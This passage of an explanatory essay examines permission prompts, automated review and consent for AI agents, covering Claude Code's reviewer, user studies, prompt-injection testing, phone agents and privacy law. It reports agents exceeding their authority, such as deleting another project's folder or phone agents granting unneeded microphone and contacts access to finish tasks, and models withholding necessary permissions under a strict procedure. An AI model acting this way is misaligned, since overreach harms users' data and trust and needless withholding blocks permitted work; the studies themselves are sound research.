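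It works less well in the invoice case. If the user marked the invoices as sensitive, the mark would follow the raw rows into report.csv, and ConLeash could stop the email. But the agent calculates the totals from the same invoices, so the totals would carry the mark too. A rule that stopped the rows would also stop the totals she asked the agent to send.

### How well did ConLeash work?

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash without users, on 984 simulated sessions with 3,538 steps in all. A language model wrote the sessions, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. It let 98.3% of the permitted calls proceed and caught 99.4% of the rest. It was less likely to get every step of a session right when the agent used tools from several sources, doing so in 82.6% of those sessions.

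The correct answers in this test came from the same definition of a boundary that ConLeash uses. The test therefore measures how consistently the program applies its own scheme, not whether people want those boundaries.

The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies. Among 1,435 tool calls, they identified 291 that crossed a boundary the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of these, while "Always allow" would have missed all 291. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder. The real sessions are better evidence than the simulated ones, although the researchers again decided what counted as a crossing. The results also suggest that ConLeash would still ask fairly often, because 278 detections come to five or six a session, or nearly one call in five.

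ConLeash could also be slow. Li and colleagues emphasise that it takes only 8.2 milliseconds to check a call against the rules, but a language model must first describe the call, which takes 4.69 seconds. Over an average session of 29 calls, that adds more than two minutes. They expect to avoid most of this delay by preparing and storing descriptions in advance. The model can also describe a call wrongly, and ConLeash then applies the rules to that wrong description.

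In a separate study, 16 people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with a conventional prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose some form of "Always Allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the conventional prompt. Every such choice in ConLeash applied only within a boundary, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean people were more careless. Existing boundaries let 41.9% of the tool calls proceed without a prompt. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

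For three further tasks, the participants wrote prohibitions of their own, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague for it to interpret, as "don't touch my photos" was. (Does making a backup count as touching?)

The main results concern which options people chose and which interface they liked, so they don't show that people refused harmful calls more often when ConLeash did ask. There is some reason to doubt it, because before the study only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. Someone with that habit may pick ConLeash's broadest option for the same reason.

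### When people write their own rules

Yan did measure what people refused. Yan recruited 113 American adults who didn't work in the software industry and asked them to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

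One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. A second group had automated review, in which a model had allowed eight actions in advance and passed the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the user. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

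| | Approved each action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average seconds spent on decisions and rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

People with their own rules saw about 40% fewer prompts than people who approved everything, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach (95% interval 8 to 32 points). They didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules. Most necessary actions went through in all three groups.

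The rules did little because most of them only told the agent to ask. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 people faced 245 instances of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and people approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

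"Ask" was a natural choice for several of the categories. If a person never lets the assistant spend money, it can't book her ride to the airport, but if she always lets it, it may also buy her a lounge pass. Private information was different, because none of the assistant's tasks that day required it. Choosing "never" would have blocked all of the overreach in that category without getting in the way of any task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that the tasks wouldn't require private information, and this is a general difficulty with rules people write before they have seen any cases.

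### Why didn't fewer prompts help?

Yan found that people with their own rules approved a larger share of each of the seven overreaching actions than people in either of the other groups. For example, they let the assistant read private messages 74% of the time, compared with 35% among people who approved each action. This runs counter to a common argument for standing rules, that they save people's attention for the requests that matter. On that view, someone who answers 11 prompts should examine each one more carefully than someone who answers 18.

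Part of this gap comes from who saw the prompts. Cautious people who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about it again, so the people who answered that request were the more willing ones. But the overall share of overreach blocked includes everything the "never" rules stopped, and it was still 20 points lower. Writing four rules may also have made people feel that the assistant was under control and that anything it still asked about was probably fine. Yan's data can't show whether this happened.

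I find the comparison between the other two groups more telling. Both saw prompts for all seven overreaching actions. People who had to approve every action also saw 11 necessary requests, while people with automated review saw only three, so most of the second group's prompts deserved a refusal. If fewer prompts were enough to make people more careful, that group should have caught more of the overreaching actions. It caught slightly fewer, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

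Cutting prompts could still help. Nobody gets worn down by 18 prompts in 11 minutes, so the study can't show how habituation changes when a programmer sees 20 prompts a day instead of 200. It does suggest that people approve overreach for reasons besides being asked too often. Some of the actions were helpful, and all 31 people whose "ask" rules produced a prompt about phoning the airport agreed to the call. Other approvals are harder to excuse. Before the simulated day began, people had said what they would want an assistant to do in particular cases. "Ask" rules later produced 56 prompts about overreach that the same people had said they would never want, and they approved 24 of them.

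Another weakness is that not all participants were randomly assigned. Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, but few ended up in the group with their own rules, so all later recruits went into that group. They may have differed from the earlier ones. When Yan repeated the analysis with only the original participants, the group with their own rules differed from the group that approved each action by 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the result. However, that analysis includes only 16 people with their own rules. The evidence for a difference between own rules and automated review was also weaker, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

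The day was scripted, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. Four broad categories are also a crude way to express what someone wants, and people might commit more readily to narrower rules. The ConLeash study hints at this. When the program offered a narrow rule for a request people could see, they made nearly half of their decisions permanent, while in Yan's study fewer than a fifth of the rules settled anything. The tasks and participants were too different for a proper comparison, but it seems plausible that people find it easier to decide about a folder in front of them than about "private information" in general.

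Yan suggests several approaches that the study did not test. Before users choose an "ask" rule, software could show them examples of the actions they would have to approve. After a user has approved several emails to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that recipient alone. For actions that are easy to undo, it could start a short countdown and proceed unless the user objects.

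Broad categories also work only if software can tell what belongs in them. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort real tools by their likely effects and then simulated "never" rules. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The people in the experiment didn't face such mistakes, because Yan had sorted the 18 actions by hand.

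### Taking a permission back

A standing rule continues to apply after the user has forgotten it, so she needs a way to find it and cancel it. Michael and Roesner checked for this in 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Only six clearly allowed people to change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other systems learned new rules from the user's answers but gave her no way to prevent or reverse this.

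The five commercial agents in the survey did better, though sometimes only slightly. In Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, someone who had given the agent access to a folder during a session could not withdraw that access. New sessions started without the permission, but it was still in force when anyone reopened the old session from the app's history. As far as the researchers could tell, users could remove it permanently only through the computer's operating system or by uninstalling the app.

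Many of the 21 proposals tried to reduce the user's effort, express rules in a precise formal language, or enforce them with software that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, but none fully did all three. The commercial agents did little of this. Codex users who turned on automated review had to accept it for every tool in the session.

If permissions expired automatically, people wouldn't have to remember to revoke as many of them. In Roesner and colleagues' phone design, a user could let a map app follow her location for one trip, and the permission ended when she stopped the tracking or closed the app. ConLeash has no way to express "allow for today". The saleswoman who let the agent search /home/ presumably meant to allow it for one customer's enquiry, but if she chose a lasting rule, the agent can still search there next month.

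## Can another AI model give approval on the user's behalf?

Another AI model can stop dangerous actions that an inattentive user would approve, and in Anthropic's tests a model stopped far more dangerous actions than people did. It is much less clear that a model can give approval on the user's behalf, because correctly guessing what the user would say is different from having her permission.

### What automated review decides

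Under Claude Code's automated review, the agent can read files and edit the current project freely. A second model checks most other actions and lets routine ones proceed. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to ordinary permission prompts.

The reviewer is supposed to check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help her. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computer cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job may belong to someone else.

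Automated review can overrule the user's standing rules. While it is on, Claude Code sets aside any rule broad enough to permit almost any command, such as one that always allows Python. This protects people who wrote such a rule just to stop the prompts. It also means that the reviewer does more than predict what the user would click.

Automated review became Claude Code's default within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview on the Team plan. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the individual and Team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started with it on every plan. Exceptions included agents that run from scripts and the configuration for American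 health-privacy rules. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer that users can turn on. Anthropic's defaults don't show how many people keep automated review on.

### Anthropic's comparison with people

In the experiment in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, automated review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the reviewer disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison:

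| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both the reviewer and the testers would have caught only six more commands than using the reviewer alone, because the testers approved almost everything. They refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed may have been harder for people to recognise too.

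We also need to know how often the reviewer blocks harmless commands, but Anthropic doesn't report this for the experiment. In March, it said that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

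In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The company warned that automated review was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Why the real sessions are hard to compare

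Anthropic's other comparison used the real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 sessions with automated review. The percentages would then imply about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful sessions with automated review, so automated review would have slightly more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage.

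Users also chose their own settings. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the most sensitive systems, where an agent can do the most damage. This alone could make automated review look safer. On the other hand, sessions with automated review may have run longer, giving the agent more chances to cause harm. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model did the grading. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show that switching to automated review would cut a user's risk by more than half.

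Anthropic's commercial interest matters here too. The company says that business customers who use automated review complete about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. (Busy teams may also be quicker to adopt the setting, so the 25% may not be entirely its effect.)

### What have outsiders found?

Two outside companies tested automated review for Anthropic. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied artificial attacks that Anthropic used to improve the reviewer, then tested it again on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with automated review.

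The second result is good for users but weak evidence for automated review, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the review. The same test gives better evidence from OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automated review. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these results.

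An independent test found a smaller benefit. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks in which the obvious approach could cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with Claude Code's automated review and 19.7% with no approval. The test used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so it doesn't measure the service Anthropic sells. The two sets of runs also used different software around the agent, and the test had no human reviewers for comparison.

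The choice of reviewing model seems to matter a lot. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested whether safety models take account of what a user has authorised when the operation stays the same. Of 24 pairs of cases, one model judged both cases correctly in only four, while another did so in 23.

Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This makes sense for any reviewer with a known error rate, though it has the same limits as a sandbox.

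### Losing sight of the agent's decisions

A user may learn something about what her agent is doing from its permission requests, even if she approves nearly all of them. Automated review removes most of those requests. Michael and Roesner complain that commercial agents tend to offer AI safeguards as the only alternative to constant requests, and that users can't always control those safeguards.

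Claude Code lets users switch modes with a key press and add prohibitions for the reviewer to enforce. But a user who doesn't know what the reviewer has allowed is unlikely to realise that she needs a prohibition.

People may prefer to set the limits themselves. Fifteen of the 16 participants in the ConLeash study preferred its boundaries to a conventional prompt, but the researchers didn't offer them automated review, so we don't know whether they would prefer boundaries to that too.

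Other people seem happy to hand the work to an AI. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 Americans illustrated stories about nine imaginary privacy agents. The three most popular agents had partial or full autonomy, and participants trusted AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. All three managed data that people had already shared. In one story, an agent helped a man deal with posts he had shared as a teenager. Participants were less enthusiastic about agents that would protect information before they shared it, which is closer to what a permission prompt does. They were also judging stories rather than working products that could make mistakes with their data.

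### Phone agents that allow too much

Handing the decision to the agent doing the task is riskier than handing it to a separate reviewer. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models as agents that operated an Android phone through its screen to do 67 tasks in five apps. A permission dialog appeared at the third step of each task, and the researchers repeated the task with four different dialogs.

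One dialog requested a permission the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm. The other three requested permissions that were merely convenient, irrelevant or too risky. In one, the clock app requested microphone access so the user could turn off alarms by voice. The agent was supposed to refuse or leave the decision to the user, since she had only asked it to set an alarm. Three experts checked the researchers' judgements about which requests to allow.

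The models granted between a quarter and two-thirds of the unnecessary permissions. The researchers then tried a short reminder to ask whether the task required the permission, and a four-step procedure for deciding. The table shows the percentage of necessary and unnecessary permissions that each model granted:

| Model | Original: necessary / unnecessary | Short reminder: necessary / unnecessary | Four steps: necessary / unnecessary |
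|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100.0 / 69.2 | 94.0 / 22.7 | 31.8 / 0.0 |
| Qwen | 95.5 / 56.1 | 92.6 / 18.2 | 52.9 / 1.5 |
| Doubao | 74.2 / 26.8 | 68.2 / 15.7 | 27.9 / 0.5 |
| GPT | 67.6 / 25.6 | 34.9 / 2.6 | 16.2 / 0.0 |

The short reminder worked quite well for Gemini and Qwen. The four steps nearly eliminated unnecessary permissions but also led the models to withhold most of the necessary ones. Without those, an app may be of little use, for example if an alarm can't send notifications.

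The task also affected what the agents allowed. In another experiment, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts so she could share playlists, an odd request from a calendar. The agents allowed it in 6 of 41 trials while working on a music task, and in 43 of 56 while working on a calendar task. The dialog was identical, so the task must have made the request seem more acceptable. The paper attributes the unnecessary approvals to the agents' drive to finish their tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show why the task matters.

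The researchers inserted the dialogs artificially and used only five apps, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary phone use. They suggest separating the agent that does the task from whatever grants permission, but they didn't test this.

### Predicting what the user would share

An agent could also use a separate model that has learned the user's preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants decided whether it could share particular data, such as a passport number or musical tastes, to complete particular tasks. They could always share, share this time, refuse this time or always refuse. The researchers' model then predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and from those of people with similar preferences.

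The model was right 85.1% of the time. About 69% of the answers in the test were "always share", so a program that approved every request would have been right that often. Without a person's earlier answers, the model was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than approving everything. Even with those answers, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where people had said never to share it.

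Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that the model act only on its confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. On the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user.

The test also left out the answers that are hardest to predict. It included only "always" and "never" answers, but more than half of participants' answers applied to one occasion and told the assistant to ask again. People who choose "ask me next time" have said that they want to make the next decision themselves, and a model that makes it for them ignores that instruction even if it predicts their answer correctly.

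As with phone permissions, a model that predicts people's choices also learns their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed some data for a task, they shared it about 78% of the time.

### An agent that answers consent requests

In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent to handle the privacy notices and cookie banners that wear people out. The agent would build a profile of the user from a short questionnaire about her knowledge and motivation, and perhaps refine it by observing her choices. It would compare each website's privacy policy with her profile and answer the routine requests itself. It might accept analytics cookies on news sites for a user unconcerned about privacy, but it would reject tracking by other companies for a user who cares a lot.

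The agent would refer unclear or risky cases to the user, explain what was uncertain, and let her review and reverse its decisions. If even the minimum consent carried too much risk, it would suggest another site. Like other ways of delegating privacy choices, this would help more with the problem of scale than with the problem of aggregation. The agent's profile of the user would also be sensitive, so Freiberger wants to keep it on the user's device.

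Freiberger's proposal is short and includes no working system or user tests. It is most convincing for refusals. Under European law, doing nothing doesn't count as consent, so an agent that rejects optional tracking leaves the user's legal position unchanged, while one that accepts it creates a new permission. Freiberger calls the agent a "decision-support tool rather than a legal proxy" and asks how far such automation can go under the GDPR.

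### Is a predicted yes consent?

The best argument for treating a predicted yes as consent is that the prediction may reflect the user's wishes better than her own click. If she approves 97% of requests, often without reading them, a model that has learned what she cares about might make choices she would endorse on reflection, and requiring her click could then seem like a formality.

A person has to give consent herself, so an AI model can't supply it by predicting what she would agree to. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to a knee operation still has to ask her. Doctors may sometimes rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted, but an agent's user can usually answer. European law also requires consent to be given by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and a prediction is neither. Many users click carelessly, which is a reason to doubt those clicks,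 but it doesn't make a prediction count as consent.

When a model approves a request because it predicts the user would say yes, it is more plausibly using delegated authority than giving the user's consent. A manager can let an assistant spend up to €500 without asking about each purchase. If the assistant buys a chair she dislikes, he still had permission to buy it. A user could likewise make one considered decision to let a model answer routine requests within limits she understands, instead of carelessly answering hundreds herself. She could withdraw that authority later.

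Delegation works only if the user chooses it. A user who leaves automated review on because it was the default is much like the film subscriber who never opened her advertising settings. Anthropic notifies users of the change, but many people don't read notices. Delegation can therefore recreate the original consent problem in a single, much broader agreement. The manager also chose her assistant, whereas the company that makes the agent usually supplies the reviewer.

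The most modest view is that automated review is only a safety check. When a bank's fraud software lets a payment through, it has found no reason to stop the payment, but it hasn't authorised it on the customer's behalf. On this view, any permission comes from the user's original instruction, and the reviewer catches some of the actions that go beyond it. This fits Claude Code's reviewer fairly well, and it lets us judge the reviewer by its errors without pretending that it gives approval for the user.

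The weakness of this view is that a safety check can let through actions that are harmless but unauthorised. An assistant that buys a $25 lounge pass has done nothing dangerous, but the traveller may not have wanted the pass. To stop such purchases, a reviewer has to interpret what she agreed to, and Anthropic's reviewer made most of its mistakes on that question.

None of these views can justify what the phone agents do. When an agent presses "Allow" for the microphone, the user has neither agreed nor told the agent to decide such things, and no separate reviewer has checked the request. Yet the phone records the same answer as if she had pressed the button herself.

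## Who should bear responsibility when approval is not informed?

The company that makes or deploys an agent should bear most of the responsibility when approval is not informed, because it decides what the user sees, how often the agent asks, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The user should bear more of it when she could easily have judged the request herself.

A record of the click can't settle who should bear responsibility, because it looks the same whether the user studied the request for a minute or pressed "Allow" without paying attention.

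### Solove's weaker kind of consent

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, such as entering someone's home, and the philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this power "moral magic". Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that most privacy consent doesn't justify this effect, because people can't realistically judge what organisations will do with their data. Yet the law tends to treat consent as either present or absent, so a careless yes permits as much as a considered one.

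Many reformers want to make consent more genuine. Solove warned earlier that documented consent can embolden companies, and he now cites cookie banners as an example. More people accept cookies than before the GDPR, but they do it to dismiss the banner.

He would have the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none. Murky consent would give a company only a weak and limited licence, which the person could withdraw and a regulator could later find invalid. In return, companies could ask for express consent less often. This is his way out of the dilemma he described in 2013, between accepting consent that means little and taking the choice away from people.

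Solove limits his argument to personal data, so it applies directly to an agent that shares a file but only by analogy to an agent that deletes one.

### Four duties and one careless click

Suppose the user booking the Lisbon trip has been clicking "Allow" all afternoon. The agent asks, "Share trip details with our hotel partner?" and she clicks "Allow" again. The trip details include a scan of her passport and three months of her calendar, which shows weekly appointments at a cancer clinic. The partner pays the agent's maker a commission on each booking. A year later, thieves steal the partner's files and take out a loan in her name.

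Solove proposes four duties for anyone who relies on murky consent. One is to obtain consent appropriately, with a method that matches the risk. A notice might be enough for low-risk uses, while the riskiest should need a warning or something that slows people down, and trickery is never acceptable. In the Lisbon case, the maker asked for a passport scan in the same small box it uses for trivial requests, and the words "trip details" hid what it was sending. A warning on every request would only have added to the user's consent fatigue.

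The company must also avoid thwarting reasonable expectations. A traveller expects a hotel to learn her name and dates, and perhaps her passport number. She doesn't expect it to receive her medical appointments, so her click would not permit the agent to share her calendar, even if the small print mentioned it. Solove bases this duty on an idealised standard of reasonableness rather than what people actually expect. That is wise, because people would soon expect agents to share calendars if every agent did so.

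Under the duty of loyalty, the agent's maker must put the user's interests before its own. The commission doesn't automatically breach this duty, since the partner hotel may have had the best room. But the maker would breach it if the agent chose that hotel for the commission when another would have taken the booking with less data. Loyalty is easier to demand of an agent's maker than of an ordinary website, because the maker sells the agent as something that works for the user.

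Finally, the company must avoid unreasonable risk. Solove points out that people can consent to become firefighters but not to buy tainted food. Whether a risk is reasonable depends partly on its benefit, so a high risk may be reasonable when a lower one is not. If the hotel needed only a passport number, sending the full scan exposed the user to identity theft without any benefit. Her consent to that would be invalid even if she had read the request carefully. The duty also covers unreasonable risks to society, though Solove says less about individual outsiders, such as the suppliers whose invoices an agent leaks.

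With these duties in place, the maker could not answer her complaint just by showing a record of her click. Solove wants companies to feel they are walking through a minefield when they use data on such weak authority. But a nervous company might protect itself with more warning boxes, which would defeat his aim of asking people less often. Regulators would have to give companies no credit for those boxes. They would also have to enforce the duties rigorously, as Solove insists, and work out what is reasonable case by case.

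Kochar and colleagues rely more on consent. They would let an agent go beyond the data its task requires, but only with "demonstrably informed" consent, which needs proof that the person understood the important terms. That could work for a passport scan sent to a hotel, if the agent asked the user to confirm exactly what the hotel would receive, but users wouldn't tolerate it for forty requests in an afternoon.

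### When can a digital choice work?

Richards and Hartzog (2019) argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* that digital consent is most likely to be valid when people rarely have to choose, can easily imagine the possible harms, and have good reasons to choose consciously and seriously. Consent becomes more suspect the further a choice is from these conditions.

Agents' requests differ too much to share one score. The ratings below are a judgement about typical cases, not measurements.

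| Request | Infrequent? | Harm easy to imagine? | Reason to take it seriously? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the fortieth command of the day | No | Sometimes | Weak, since the others were harmless |
| Pay €212 for a flight | Yes | Yes | Strong, since it is her money |
| Send report.csv to the auditor | Usually | No, because the screen doesn't show what is in the file | Moderate, but nothing looks wrong |
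| Share trip details with a partner | Usually | No, because it depends on what the partner does later | Weak, since any harm comes later |
| "Always allow" | Yes | No, because it covers actions nobody has seen yet | Weak, since clicking makes the prompts stop |

The payment does well on all three conditions, so there is a good case for asking about payments and treating the answer as real consent. The command does badly mainly because of the first condition. A vivid harm doesn't help much if people have stopped looking at the requests, as Anthropic's planted command suggested.

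The "always allow" button shows why asking less often isn't enough. People make fewer decisions, but it is harder for them to imagine what each one could lead to. Solove describes a similar trade-off in an American law that required a company to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed which video she had watched. After Netflix lobbied for a change, Congress allowed a single consent to cover every video for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that someone who gives blanket consent may not think of the one film she would rather keep private.

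Richards and Hartzog would keep consent, but they think the law relies on it too much. They would rather have rules that give people grounds to trust companies, so that consent matters less. For an agent's user, this could mean knowing that the maker has to limit what data partners receive, whether or not she reads the permission request.

### The person who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system she barely controlled goes wrong. Elish developed the idea by studying well-known accidents and how the media covered them. The name comes from the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

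*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to a worker who reviews 300 of an agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. If she approves a bad proposal, her employer can say that a human signed it off. The paper argues that her approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and that the employer should fix the earlier step where the agent went wrong.

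The law partly supports this view. Under the GDPR, an organisation that decides how to use personal data remains accountable for that use even when a reviewer has approved it. The EU's AI Act treats human oversight of high-risk systems as a safeguard, not as a way to shift accountability. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions. The organisation may also still be able to sack the reviewer, even though it remains accountable to the public.

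A private user can end up in the same position. If an agent deletes her photographs, she bears the loss, and the maker can point out that she approved it. One way to judge her share of the blame is to compare her decision with what a reasonably careful person would have done, given the same information and the same number of requests. If most people would also have approved the deletion, the maker could have foreseen the mistake and planned for it. But a programmer who switches off delete protection to save time deserves more of the blame if files disappear, because he removed the safeguard himself.

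Limiting what a human overseer can do may make a system safer, but *Don't blame me* (2026) points out that it also weakens the link between her actions and the outcome, and in extreme cases makes her a scapegoat. The same applies to automated review. A user whose agent seldom consults her may be safer, but it would be unfair to blame her for an action she never saw just because a stop button was on the screen.

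### The case for leaving the risk with users

People who use agents know what they want done, gain from delegating it, and should be free to accept some risk in return. A programmer who lets an agent run unattended on a spare copy of a project may judge the danger better than a regulator could. If makers were liable for every approval that a user later regretted, they might raise prices, remove useful features or add even more prompts. Users who never bore the losses from their own carelessness would also have less reason to read requests before approving them.

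Solove accepts much of this but still wants to leave people room to make unwise choices. He quotes the law professor Nancy Kim, who argues that human limitations don't justify taking decisions away from people.

But freedom to accept a risk is a weak defence when the user didn't know about it. The traveller never decided to risk having her passport scan stolen, because she didn't know the agent was sending it. A user also can't accept a risk for other people.

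Economists who study law often argue that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Only the traveller knows which week she is free, so if the prompt plainly showed the wrong dates and she approved them, the loss should be hers. With deletions, the agent's maker may be able to prevent losses more cheaply than users can. Suppose an agent has a million users, and each approves 1,000 deletions a year, including one mistake that costs her $100. At five cents a check, checking every deletion would cost users $50 million a year. Suppose also that the maker could prevent nearly all the losses with a recycle bin that cost $5 million, a tenth as much. As long as users bear the $100 million in losses, the maker has little financial reason to build one unless they threaten to leave.

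### Refusing once for every website

One official response to consent overload is the preference signal, a standing answer that a browser sends to every website. According to Kochar and colleagues, two early versions, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track, failed because nothing enforced them. The first let websites describe their practices in a form software could read, and the second let users object to tracking.

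A third, Global Privacy Control, tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. Kollnig (2026), in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*, says that twelve US states legally require websites to honour it. California has passed a law that will require every browser to offer such a signal by January 2027. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement cases, and Kochar and colleagues report that compliance is improving slowly.

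In 2024 Solove still doubted that software could make good privacy choices for people, but he conceded that refusing everything is easy to automate. Global Privacy Control takes roughly this approach, sending one refusal that covers the sale and sharing of personal data but not other uses.

### Europe's cookie banners

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed something similar for the EU. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the Commission wanted to reduce "cookie consent fatigue" by requiring websites to accept automated answers to consent requests and requiring browser manufacturers to let users give them. The EU's member states removed these requirements from their own version, which they agreed on 21 October 2026.

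| | EU law now | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must websites obey a preference set in the browser? | No | Yes, with an exception for news media | No |
| How long must a website wait to ask again after a refusal? | No fixed period | At least six months | At least four months |
| Which cookies need no consent? | Those necessary for the service | More than now | More than now, including some for security and measuring audiences |

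Only the first column is binding. The member states' position also includes one-click refusal, as Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit* reports, but the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera* says that members of Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its position around February 2027.

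Kollnig attributes the resistance to a fear, which he says Google encouraged, that browser signals would cut news companies' advertising income. He replies that online advertising has not collapsed in the United States. He has worked on such signals, so he is hardly neutral, but the American experience is evidence against the more dramatic predictions. Germany already has a legal framework for services that manage people's consent, but *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* reports that websites may ignore their signals.

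The member states' text also says companies may rely on their "legitimate interests", instead of consent, when they use personal data to develop or operate AI systems. Cornelißen notes that many companies already do this for training, though its legality has been disputed. Companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. The change could spare people some requests, but Solove's bargain also requires strong duties in return, and replacing consent with another legal ground doesn't supply all of them.

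### Preference signals for agents

The GDPR's general rules on consent and accountability already apply when a company's agent handles personal data. Kochar and colleagues write that the United States has no legal framework for AI agents and that most states still lack a comprehensive privacy law. They propose preferences that would follow a user's data from one agent to the next. These would cover whether an agent may be present, what data it may collect, how it may use and share that data, whether it may stay after the task, and which decisions it may make alone.

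The researchers built eight prototypes to show that this is technically possible. In one, a user asked for help planning a trip to Japan, and her agent attached her preferences to every message it sent to other agents. She got the same itinerary she would have got without them, but the system kept nothing about the trip afterwards. In another, a software update gave an assistant two new tools, one for sending email and one for tracking the user's behaviour. Both stayed off because the user hadn't agreed to them at sign-up.

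The travel-booking prototype comes closest to the passport case. When the user's preferences are switched on, the platform's default settings no longer count as her consent. The agent has to ask before any type of action she hasn't explicitly allowed, and if she isn't there to answer, it declines the action.

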